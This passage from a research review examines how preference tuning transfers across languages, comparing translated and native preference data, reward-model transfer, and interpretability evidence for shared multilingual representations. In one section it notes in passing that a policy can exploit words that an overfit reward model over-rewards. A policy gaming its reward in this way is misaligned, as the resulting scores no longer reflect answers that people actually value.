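RLHF did better than imitation alone in every row, by between 0.3 and 2.5 points. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so several of these models scored only slightly above chance. Giving every language the same translated data is evidently not enough to produce the same effect in each. On ARC, RLHF raised BLOOM's average by 2.5 points in high-resource languages but by only 0.5 in low-resource ones.

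Dang and colleagues note that newer models with no preference tuning, including Cohere's Aya 23, outperform Okapi, and they suspect that Okapi's translated preference data is the reason. They argue that translated data contains translationese, the traces that translation leaves in the wording of a text, and that repeating the same comparisons in every language makes the data less varied. But Aya 23 also has a different base model, so its better results are only weak evidence that translation hurt Okapi. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the harms and benefits of translation are hard to separate experimentally.

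The translated tests are another weakness because, as *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) notes, automatic translation preserves the cultural biases of English benchmarks. A model that has learned American assumptions from translated training data could therefore do well on these tests.

Okapi also cannot show whether translation makes a single model give similar answers across languages, because the researchers trained a separate model for each language and tested only accuracy. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) still uses Okapi's data, taking 12,000 samples per language for DPO.

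### What developers disclose

NVIDIA has published preference data that avoids translated prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons, including 8,063 in 13 languages other than English. The multilingual prompts come from conversations that users had shared publicly. Seventeen language models generated the answers, and three to five fluent speakers judged each pair. The researchers told the speakers to mark down answers in the wrong language. Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual part, or about 2,400 comparisons, while Indonesian has about 170.

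Wang and colleagues say that preference data needs to cover more languages because their speakers increasingly use language models. They know of no evidence on how well a language model can replace a specialist human judge. The prompts and judgements in their data are native rather than translated, but the models that wrote the answers may have learned from translated text.

At Cohere, Dang and colleagues translated prompts because many languages have little good preference data and collecting more is expensive. They avoided relying on translated answers because of translationese, the unnatural wording common in translated text. *CM-Align* (2025) argues that translated preference data contains errors, and that rewards based on translation or on comparison with English are also unreliable.

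Other developers give much less detail. Tran and colleagues could not find out which languages Meta used in tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, but this does not show which languages the specialists worked in or whether the companies also translated data. None of these documents describes how the preference data was made for GPT-5.4 or Claude, the two most consistent models on the Swiss referendum questions.

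When a developer does not say whether it translated its preference data, both translation and English-only tuning are reasonable guesses. Of the nine general preference datasets that Wang and colleagues compare, only their own and the one from the volunteer project Open Assistant are multilingual. A developer relying on public data could translate an English dataset, or tune on English alone and let the effects transfer to other languages.

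### Translated and native data compared

Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, compared native with translated preference data directly. They collected questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and native speakers rated answers to them, most of which language models had written. The researchers then tuned four models with DPO, either on this data or on general preference data. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 10 on 150 held-out questions per culture. These are the scores for questions about Chinese culture, asked in Chinese:

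| Preference data | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 6.49 | 7.29 | 3.78 | 3.53 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | 6.38 | 7.55 | 4.16 | 3.31 |
| OpenOrca, translated | 6.26 | 7.43 | 3.26 | 3.48 |
| HelpSteer3, native | 6.13 | 7.00 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| CARE, native | 6.90 | 7.61 | 4.89 | 3.61 |

CARE did better than both translated datasets for all four models, although its lead for Qwen was less than 0.1 points. This advantage could come from its native judgements, its subject matter or both, because CARE's questions are about culture, like the test's, while the translated datasets are general. In Arabic, its lead over translated UltraFeedback was at most about 0.2 points, and for Llama the translated data did very slightly better.

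HelpSteer3 is a fairer comparison because it is native but general. In Chinese, it did worse than both translated datasets for Gemma and Qwen, better than both for Mistral, and about as well as OpenOrca for Llama. In Japanese, it beat translated OpenOrca for three of the four models, despite having about 200 comparisons to OpenOrca's 12,900. The datasets also differ in size, prompts and judges, so these results don't establish that native data is better in general.

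Guo and colleagues also varied which cultures the comparisons covered while keeping the language the same. Tuning Llama only on Chinese-language comparisons about foreign cultures lowered its score on questions about Chinese culture, and a mixture of Chinese and foreign topics gave the best result. Whether preference data written in Chinese makes a model better at Chinese culture therefore depends partly on the topics it covers.

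All these scores measure how well answers suit a culture. To learn whether translated data makes answers more similar across languages, researchers would have to tune one copy of a model on translated data and another on native data, then compare how much each copy's answers differ between languages.

### The argument for the translation explanation

The translation explanation rests on three premises:

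1. The developer trained the model on translations of the same preferences.
2. The model learned its behaviour in each language from those translations.
3. Without them, its behaviour would have differed more between languages.

A developer's technical report can establish the first premise but not the other two, because a model may train on data that has little effect on it.

Okapi partly supports the second premise. Each of its models was tuned in a single language and usually improved, so models can learn from translated instructions and from rankings made in English. But the improvement was in accuracy, and a model trained on all the languages at once could learn the same thing in other ways.

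The two explanations conflict over the third premise. DPO gives little weight to comparisons that the policy already orders correctly. If tuning on English has raised the expression inside $\sigma$ to 3 for a translated Korean pair, the pair's weight is 0.05, compared with 0.5 before any tuning, so the pair will hardly change the model. The developer could then truthfully report training on translated data, even though that data had almost no effect on how similar the model's answers are across languages.

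Existing evidence counts against the third premise for at least some behaviours. InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages with very little training data in those languages, and DPO on English data alone reduced toxicity in 17 languages. Dang and colleagues found that preference tuning on English data alone can improve answers in other languages. But translation may still be needed to make the effect equally strong in every language, or for behaviours that transfer poorly.

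### What the explanation predicts

If translated preference data causes the similar answers across languages, preference tuning should have much weaker effects in a language left out of that data. This prediction best distinguishes the two explanations, because shared representations should carry the effects over to that language. The base model has to know the language well, since poor knowledge could weaken the effects under either explanation.

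Translated data should also leave traces of translationese in the model's writing. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) shows that the wording of training data affects output. When a Llama-based translation system was trained on examples rewritten to sound more natural, the perplexity of its German translations fell from 56.5 to 40.0. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower values suggest more natural wording. The system was trained to imitate the examples, not with preference tuning.

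In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of translation in text from finished models. They trained classifiers to distinguish speeches originally written in a language from human translations into it, using features such as sentence length and the frequency of common words. They then had two models continue speeches from the European Parliament. The classifiers labelled 60.2% of the German texts and 56.6% of the Spanish texts from Gemini 2.0 Flash as translated, compared with 37.6% and 34.7% of those from Llama 3.3 70B. The English classifier also labelled some of the models' English texts as translated, but on a more carefully filtered dataset it flagged almost none, while the German rate remained 18 to 26 points higher.

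Readers may not notice these traces. A native speaker who checked a small sample of German sentences marked none of Gemini's as translated. The models avoided odd words typical of translations, such as *äußerst* ("extremely"), but they used common words such as *auch* ("also") in a way closer to translated text. Valentini and colleagues think preference tuning may have removed the more obvious signs.

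These results are consistent with both explanations. As Valentini and colleagues point out, the models may have learned from translated text, or they may process German through representations shaped mostly by English. If they did learn from translated text, it could have been in the pretraining data rather than the preference data. The models' Greek and Pashto looked less translated than their German and Spanish, possibly because less translated text exists in those languages, though the researchers also suggest that word order may play a role.

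AI judges may also have a bias related to translated text. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) tries to correct this bias. Depending on the judge, preference tuning could add translationese or remove it.

If translated preference data makes the answers similar, models should also carry English cultural defaults into other languages, such as addressing a boss by her first name in a Korean message. But English-only tuning could have the same effect through shared representations. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) offers another possible cause, arguing that tuning concentrates on reasoning, coding and alignment and leaves little room for cultural material.

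Translation mistakes would distinguish between the two explanations better than cultural defaults would. Suppose an error reversed a preference in the German data only. If the similarity comes from translated data, the model should get that choice wrong in German and right in English. If it comes from fully shared representations, the English data and the faulty German data would affect the same internal states, so the model should make much the same choice in both languages.

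## Preference tuning that transfers without translation

Several research teams have trained models on preferences in one language and tested them in others. If tuning on English data alone improves a model's German answers, the improvement doesn't require German preference data. But transfer can happen in the reward model, which scores answers, or in the policy, which writes them. Only transfer in the policy shows that the model people talk to applies what it learned in one language to another.

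### Two places where transfer can happen

Suppose a developer has English preference data and wants better answers in Spanish. The developer can train a reward model on the English data, have the policy answer Spanish prompts, and train the policy on the reward model's scores. The reward model must then score a language absent from its preference data, but the policy learns from its own Spanish answers. Alternatively, the developer can tune the policy on English comparisons alone and then prompt it in Spanish.

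If a policy had no parameters in common between Spanish and English, an English-trained reward model could still improve its Spanish, because the policy would be trained on its own Spanish responses. Tuning the policy directly on English comparisons would not change its Spanish. A shared reward model can therefore work well even if nothing transfers between languages in the policy.

A reward model is usually a language model with a scoring layer added, so its success in Spanish suggests that it uses some of the same internal representations for English and Spanish. But this is evidence about the reward model, which developers often discard after training.

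### Reward models that judge other languages

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested reward models on summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For each language, they trained a separate reward model on between about 7,700 and 14,000 human ratings of summaries, and trained a policy to imitate example summaries. Both models started from mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters. They then paired every policy with every reward model.

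They used the reward models for reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, and for best-of-n, in which the policy generates 64 summaries of the same text and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Best-of-n does not change the policy, so its results can only be evidence about the reward model.

PaLM-2-L, a large language model from Google, compared each chosen summary with an ordinary one from the same policy. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. These are the best-of-n win rates for three kinds of reward model:

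| Reward model's training data | German | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English ratings | 56.4 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
| English ratings, machine-translated | 47.9 | 63.3 | 64.9 | 64.5 | 53.1 |
| Ratings in the language itself | 52.3 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 58.0 |

The English reward model did best in all five languages. In 26 of the 30 pairings where the reward model and the policy had different languages, the chosen summaries beat the ordinary ones, and in 17 the foreign reward model did better than the one trained in the policy's own language.

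Translating the ratings lowered the average win rate over the 30 pairings from 58.8% to 57.5%. Most of that drop came from the English ratings. For the other five source languages, translation changed the win rate by only about 0.4 points on average.

Human judges also preferred the English summaries written after reinforcement learning, choosing them 61.4% of the time when the reward model was English and 66.2% when it was Vietnamese. Each figure comes from 250 comparisons, so the margin of error is about six points. These judgements confirm that reward models transfer, but there are too few of them to show that a foreign reward model is better than a native one.

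Wu and colleagues suggest that overfitting explains why foreign reward models can do better than same-language ones. A Spanish reward model may have learned to give extra points for certain Spanish words, and a Spanish policy can exploit this by using them. The words an English reward model over-rewards rarely appear in Spanish text, so the policy has less to exploit. To test this, the researchers tried to predict the reward models' scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variation when a reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another, a small difference that gives the idea only weak support. Overfitting would also explain why translated ratings did worse, but so would translation errors.

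Some of the transfer may not depend on meaning, because a reward model that favoured long answers would work in any language. In a second experiment, on chatbot conversations, the English reward model picked the answer that people preferred in 68.4% of Spanish comparisons, while a rule based only on length did so in 68.1%. The conversation reward models agreed with the length rule on 72.6% of comparisons, against about 57% expected by chance, so length did not determine all of their choices.

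Wu and colleagues did not find that transfer worked better between similar languages. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the grammatical and phonetic features they tested predicted which pairings worked. The amount of text in mT5's pretraining did not predict this either. With only six languages, though, they could have missed a moderate effect.

The policies in this study depended heavily on data in their own language. When the researchers replaced the native example summaries with machine translations of English ones, the best-of-n win rates with the English reward model fell below 50% in all five languages. Part of the drop came from style, because the English examples summarised different kinds of articles. Even so, the English reward model could not compensate for training the policy on translated examples.

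### English preferences against their translations

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared reward models trained on English preference data with reward models trained on translations of the same data. They collected 86,000 English comparisons, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained reward models on each version, using 3-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. They tested the reward models on translations of RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

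| Test language | Llama, translated data | Llama, English data | Qwen, translated data | Qwen, English data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

English data gave better results in every case, but much of its lead came from the reasoning questions, which include mathematics and programming. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama model was 26.7 points ahead on reasoning and 14 points behind on ordinary chat. Without the reasoning questions, it would have been almost 3 points behind overall. English data may have led on reasoning because machine translation damaged the code and formulas in the translated data.

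The lead also shrank with the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, where the English reward model was less than a point ahead in Italian and Korean and 0.9 points behind in Spanish. All the data in this study came from English comparisons, so the study did not test native preference data. The results show that a reward model built on a multilingual base model may gain little from translating its training data.

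Hong and colleagues think English worked best because training on it changed the base model's representations the least. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how similar its internal states were across the languages. The states were most alike in the reward models trained on Korean, while those of the models trained on English stayed closest to the base model's. This complicates a simple version of the shared-representation explanation, in which more similar states always mean better transfer. A model that represents every language identically may have lost distinctions it needs to judge answers. The researchers did not change the representations directly, so the link between representations and accuracy is only a correlation.

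Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to tune a policy. They translated 10,000 prompts into each of four languages, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four answers to each prompt, and used the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest for DPO. With the English reward model, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. In all four languages, the English reward model did at least as well as the one trained on translated data. But Hong and colleagues tuned a separate copy of the policy for each language, on prompts and answers in that language, so only the reward model transferred across languages.

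### An English-tuned policy as the judge

*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding* uses an English-tuned policy as the judge. It tests three ways of scoring answers in other languages and compares the resulting choices with GPT-4o's on 100 pairs of answers per language. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the choices matched.

| What the English-tuned model reads | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
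|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, original answer | 61 | 62 | 67 | 69 |
| Prompt and answer both in the language | 56 | 57 | 54 | 57 |
| English prompt, answer translated into English | 46 | 47 | 46 | 48 |

When the prompt and answer were both in the other language, the model did only slightly better than guessing, which would give 50%. It did better when the prompt was in English, with an added instruction to answer in the other language. The preferences it had learned from English were therefore easier to apply to a German answer when part of the input was still English. With the answers translated into English, the model showed no sign of useful judgement, perhaps because the translations distorted them. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points.

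The researchers used the best of these methods to rank the policy's own answers in every language, then ran DPO on the rankings. Over two rounds, the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.27% to 18.24%. This gain came from transfer in the judge, since the policy was by then training on answers in each language. Gains also varied by language. In a separate run, the win rate before adjusting for answer length rose from 14.17% to 29.55% in Thai but only from 3.43% to 6.28% in Swahili.

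Later work on reward models gives mixed results. *CroCo*'s English-trained reward model worked for most languages. However, *mR3* (2025) reports that R3, a family of reward models trained only on English, had the best scores on the English RewardBench but did worse on three multilingual tests. Multilingual training narrowed that gap. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on high-resource languages were often unreliable in low-resource Indian languages. English training data may be enough for judging answers in Spanish or Italian, but not in every language.

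### Policies that improve in untrained languages

The starting model in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* provides a simple test of transfer in the policy. It was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, fine-tuned on example conversations and then trained with DPO on English comparisons. The paper reports its scores before and after DPO, and the scores of a version tuned on English with KTO, which uses single answers marked as good or bad instead of pairs. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length because AI judges tend to favour longer answers.

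| Model | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 9.02 | 6.34 | 3.96 | 3.71 | 4.73 |
| After DPO on English | 17.24 | 11.32 | 11.05 | 10.17 | 11.56 |
| After KTO on English | 14.99 | 13.21 | 10.72 | 10.14 | 11.55 |

DPO raised the win rate by 8.2 points in English and by 5.0 to 7.1 points in the other four languages. With KTO, those four languages each gained slightly more than English did. The preference data for both models contained no translations, and no reward model scored any Spanish or German answers, so the transfer took place in the policy. This result fits the finding that English-only DPO reduces toxicity in other languages.

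Dang and colleagues tested transfer to more languages. They started with Aya 23 8B, which Cohere had pretrained and instruction-tuned in 23 languages but not preference-tuned. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and a Cohere reward model ranked the answers. One training set had 50,000 English prompts and no translated text. Another had 10,000 prompts each in English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese. Two more covered all 23 languages, with 50,000 and 230,000 prompts.

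The researchers tuned Aya on each set with DPO and with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates new answers throughout training and a reward model scores them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the tuned model's answers with the original Aya's on 200 instructions per language. Ties were possible, so a win rate below 50% can still mean an improvement. The table gives the results for languages absent from the preference data.

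| Preference data | Method | Languages left out | Wins (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | DPO | 22 | 42.9 | 40.9 |
| English only | RLOO | 22 | 46.3 | 39.3 |
| Five languages | DPO | 18 | 43.3 | 39.5 |
| Five languages | RLOO | 18 | 54.9 | 35.5 |

After DPO on English alone, Aya's wins in the other languages exceeded its losses by only 2 points, which could be chance even over some 4,400 comparisons. In English its lead was 18.5 points, so most of the improvement stayed in English. Improvement transferred much more in the English-tuned Llama model. Aya could already follow instructions in all 23 languages, which may have left less for English comparisons to improve, but the two studies also differ in their training data, settings and opponents.

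RLOO transferred better. After training on five languages, the model led the original Aya by 19.4 points in the 18 languages left out of training. The reported averages imply a lead of about 16 points in the five training languages, so it improved about as much in languages it had not trained on. This is strong evidence that the policy itself can transfer preferences.

The reason five languages worked so much better than one is less clear. In the multilingual data, the rejected answer was usually a translation from English. A model could learn from German and Turkish examples to avoid translated-sounding text, then do the same in French. It could not learn this from the English comparisons, which contained no translations. If this is the reason, translated answers served as bad examples that helped the model in languages they were not written in.

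### Results from newer models

*GRPO Beyond English* tested transfer in nine newer models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families, using reinforcement learning on puzzles in areas such as arithmetic, logic and geometry. The main reward was for correct answers, so this was not preference tuning, but it is still a useful test of how far training in one language changes a policy in others. The researchers trained models separately in each of 11 languages and also tested them in three languages that no run had used.

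| Language of the test | Gain after English training | Gain after training in that language |
|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9 | 26.4 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 |

Gains are in percentage points, averaged over the models. English training achieved 87% of the possible gain in German but only 54% in Swahili. It also raised scores by 23.5 points in Korean, one of the three unused languages. On kinds of puzzles absent from the training data, English training raised scores by 9.1 points in English and by 5.9 to 9.7 points in the other languages.

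These models did much of their reasoning in English, which the runs in this comparison rewarded with a bonus. Models trained this way on one language still reasoned in English about 90% of the time when a question came in an untrained language. A model that reads a Korean puzzle, works it out in written English and then gives the answer can reuse its English training without having learned to reason in Korean. This kind of transfer does not require Korean and English to share the internal states used in reasoning. Preference-tuned models that answer directly cannot do this, at least not in visible text.

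The researchers found that, depending on the model, training in some languages caused large drops in performance in other languages or tasks. Safety training also tends to transfer less well to low-resource languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) found this in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* when they tuned two Llama models on English refusals alone.

### What transfer implies about translated data

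Transfer in the policy shows that translated preference data is not necessary for at least some improvement in other languages, but translated data may still have an effect when a developer uses it. In an invented example, a model refuses 20% of harmful requests in German. Tuning on English refusals raises this to 80%, tuning on their German translations also raises it to 80%, and using both raises it to 85%. Removing either set from the combined data would lower the refusal rate by only five points, because the other set is enough to produce most of the improvement.

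Dang and colleagues' results suggest that preference data in more languages can help. With DPO, the tuned model's average lead over the original Aya across all 23 languages was 2.7 points after English-only training, 9.9 points when the same number of prompts covered every language, and 11.2 points with the larger set. With RLOO, the lead was 7.5 points for English only, 18.6 for five languages and 16.0 for all 23. On a summarization test, however, RLOO won 70.7% of comparisons with all 23 languages and 65.1% with five. The prompts outside English were translations, so these gains depended partly on translation, even though the answers were not simply translated English preferences.

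These win rates also do not measure how similar a model's answers are across languages, because the judges compared German answers with each other, not with the model's English answers to the same questions. The instructions in Dang and colleagues' main test left out cultural and geographical references, which removes many of the questions on which good answers might differ between languages. Wu and colleagues expect reward models to transfer less well on culture-specific tasks, because their method assumes that a good answer in one language is also good in another.

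### Whether English-only training is really English-only

One objection to these experiments is that no modern model learns from English alone. According to Hong and colleagues, about 8% of Llama 3's 15 trillion pretraining tokens were multilingual. Those roughly 1.2 trillion tokens are likely to include translated web pages, and questions and answers in many languages. A model that improves in German after English tuning may have learned a lot about good German answers before the tuning.

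Parallel text in pretraining does not explain the improvement itself. The Llama model had the same pretraining before and after DPO on English comparisons, yet its German win rate rose from 3.71% to 10.17%. Parallel text also does little to support the translation explanation, which is about translated preference data. It could be one reason languages come to share representations, which the shared-representation explanation allows for. The experiments did not vary the pretraining text, so they cannot show how much the transfer depends on it.

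The objection is stronger against the claim that English tuning taught the models something new in German. Pretraining may already have given them the ability to write a helpful German answer, and English tuning may only have made them use it more often, as seems to have happened with InstructGPT's French story. This is even more likely for Aya 23, because Cohere had already trained it on instructions and answers in all 23 languages. English tuning could then have transferred a general tendency to answer like a good assistant, with the details coming from what the model already knew in each language. Testing for general helpfulness cannot separate these possibilities, because every language with much text online contains examples of it. A preference that appears nowhere in the pretraining text would be a better test, since a model could only have learned it from the English comparisons.

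## What languages share inside a model

English preference data can change a model's German answers only if the model uses some of the same internal computations for both languages. Researchers look for these shared computations in the model's internal states. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors one after another, and the model turns the last vector into probabilities for the next token. The internal states are the vectors at the intermediate layers.

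### Similar states and shared states

English and German share a representation if a model's internal states for the same meaning are similar in both languages and changing those states changes the output in both.

A model may use similar internal states differently in each language, so similarity alone does not ensure that training in one language will change answers in another. Suppose a direction in a model's activation space marks requests as dangerous, and it is active for a question about bleach and ammonia in both English and German. If later layers use that direction only in English text, strengthening its link to refusals will not change the German answers.

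The clearest evidence that models represent different languages similarly comes from models that share no parameters. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had each learned a single language. It used CKA, a measure of whether sentences with similar states in one model also have similar states in the other. On translated sentences, the English and German models scored 0.82 out of 1. Randomly paired sentences scored an average of 0.17 across 36 pairs of languages. Despite this similarity, further training of the English model could not change the German one.

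Making states more similar within one model doesn't reliably help either. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained XLM-R, a multilingual model that analyses text but does not write it, to give a sentence and its translation more similar states. They then trained it to classify sentences in English and tested it in nine other languages. When they trained only a final classification layer, the aligned models were 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the original. When they trained the whole model, alignment made almost no difference. The original model had less room to improve in that case, because full training had already brought it to 88% accuracy, compared with 72% for the final layer alone. Still, measures of similarity did not reliably predict whether alignment would help or hurt.

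### Reading the middle layers as words

To choose its next token, a model multiplies its final vector by a matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. Vectors have the same number of entries at every layer, so researchers can apply this matrix to a vector from an earlier layer and see which token the model would choose if it stopped there, a method they call the logit lens.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama-2, whose pretraining text was about 90% English. In one task, the model translated French, German or Russian words into Chinese. Given *fleur*, it produced the correct Chinese word, but the middle layers gave the English "flower". In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first 40. English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and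 Chinese took over in the last ten. In most languages, the English word also appeared first when the model only had to repeat a word.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts, and that English words lie closest to those concepts because the model saw so much English in pretraining. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English, works out the answer and translates it back, because the logit lens detects only the part of a vector that affects the choice of the next word, and much of each middle-layer vector pointed in other directions.

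Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, give English a larger role. They had four models write whole sentences in other languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. English equivalents appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words such as "the" and "and".

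The logit lens only reads states, so Schut and colleagues also changed them using steering vectors. For example, subtracting a model's state for "hate" from its state for "love" gives a vector that, when added to the model's states, makes it more likely to write about love. Vectors made from English text generally worked better in other languages than vectors made from text in those languages. Schut and colleagues argue that in a language-neutral space, vectors from every language would work about equally well. The English vectors may instead have been less noisy because the models had learned English best. Under either explanation, vectors made from English changed what the models wrote in other languages, which should happen if the languages share internal representations.

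They also tested whether a model stores a fact separately from the language that expresses it. If it does, its states should be roughly the sum of two parts:

$$h(\text{capital of Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}$$

$$h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}$$

Averaging the two states would then keep the Ottawa part and mix only the languages. When the researchers did this, each model's accuracy was generally between its accuracies in the two languages, and the models tended to answer in English.

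### Features that several languages use

A single number in a vector usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders get around this by rewriting each vector $x$ as a sum of features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction that represents one feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. The list contains thousands of features, but nearly all of the $f_i$ are zero for any one token. The active features are often easy to interpret, such as "plural noun".

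Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features shared across languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each of 23 languages, they trained simple classifiers to detect grammatical properties, such as number, gender and tense, from the model's middle layer. They found the 32 features that affected each classifier most. For the same property, different languages shared up to half of these features, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The overlap was about as large in Llama, which was trained mostly on English, as in Aya.

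Removing every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the Llama classifiers' accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. Most of the information the classifiers used was therefore in a small set of highly multilingual features. But the classifiers are separate from the model, which might not use the same features when it writes.

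To check this, the researchers changed one feature at a time while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Raising or lowering a single feature often turned a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural. This meets both conditions for a shared representation. But the researchers had to tune the strength of the change for each concept and language, often to values far outside the normal range, and some changes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a classifier seemed to affect the model's writing much less.

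Grammar is an easier case for shared features than opinions or refusals, because a plural is much the same thing in French and German. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that shared features help explain why English-only tuning reduces toxicity in other languages, but they did not test toxicity or any other behaviour that comes from preference tuning.

### Swapping states between prompts

Activation patching is a more direct test of whether languages share a state. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy a state from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. If a state from an English prompt can replace its German counterpart, the model uses the two interchangeably.

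In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used patching on four-option reading-comprehension questions. They chose questions that the base Gemma-3-4B model answered correctly in one language but not in another, and copied the model's internal state at the end of the prompt from the successful run into the failed one. Copying it at layer 16 of 34 gave the right answer 22% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Copying it at layer 17 raised this to 71%. A state copied from a different question never did better than about 26%, so the improvement depended on the content of the question.

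However, the copied state may contain little more than the answer. The model answers with a letter from A to D, which is the same in every language, and it may already have selected that letter by layer 17. Qian and Scherrer also tested translation, which cannot succeed by copying a letter. Copying in a state from the same layer of a successful translation of the same sentence improved the output slightly, while copying in a state from another sentence made it worse.

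*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) tested five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on school math problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The study described each model state with 128 active features and, for the same problem in two languages, counted how many features were active in both.

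| Model | Features active in both languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 11–15%, rising to 50–62% in deeper layers |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% |

They then replaced the values of these common features with the values from the other language. If the values are interchangeable, the next-token probabilities should barely change. Swapping values between two versions of the same problem usually changed the output less than using values from another problem or random values. The comparison with random values matters because a feature that has no effect on the output would also pass a swapping test.

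Bogdanov and Huang trained a second set of autoencoders to produce similar features for the same problem in every language. The features' similarity across languages, measured by CKA, rose at nearly every layer in every model. In the Qwen models, swapping also became less disruptive per feature at all 25 layers. In Gemma it became more disruptive at all 16 layers. In Llama, which had the largest gains in CKA, it became less disruptive at only 7 of 17. The models had not changed, so training the autoencoders differently is enough to produce more similar features.

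The low figures for Llama and Phi are weak evidence that those models keep their languages apart. The researchers used only problems that a model had solved in all six languages, which left about 60 problems each for Llama and Phi and 137 to 202 for the others. Autoencoders with so little data may miss shared features. Brinkmann and colleagues found much more overlap in a larger Llama model, although they counted only the features most relevant to one grammatical property. A model that reasoned in written English even when the question was in another language would also score higher on this measure. Still, the models differ enough that a result for Gemma may not hold for Llama.

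### Whether the shared space is English

If a shared space exists only because English dominates the training text, a model trained without English should not have one. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training small models (12 layers, about 178 million parameters) from scratch. They varied the share of English in the training text from 90% down to 20%, and trained one more model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English.

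The researchers extracted features with a method related to sparse autoencoders. They scored a feature 1 if it was active equally often in every language and 0 if it was active in only one. In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. The model trained without English had the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so sharing in the middle layers doesn't depend on English.

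This score measures only when features are active. A feature that responds to commas would get a high score without representing any shared meaning. Harrasse and colleagues intervened on their models, but they changed late-layer features that control the output language, not the multilingual features in the middle layers. Their experiment also doesn't show that a model trained mostly on English is neutral between languages. As the share of English in the training data rose, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones grew from 77% to 84%.

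Translation experiments by Qian and Scherrer suggest why English appears so often in the middle layers. At layers 15 and 16, copying in a state from a prompt that asked for an English translation switched the output to English, and this worked just as well when that prompt contained an unrelated sentence. Content could be transferred only from layer 17 onward, and the model selected a target language other than English around layer 24. They found the same order in versions of Qwen and Llama. Some of the English that the logit lens detects may therefore be a default output language, separate from the meaning of the text.

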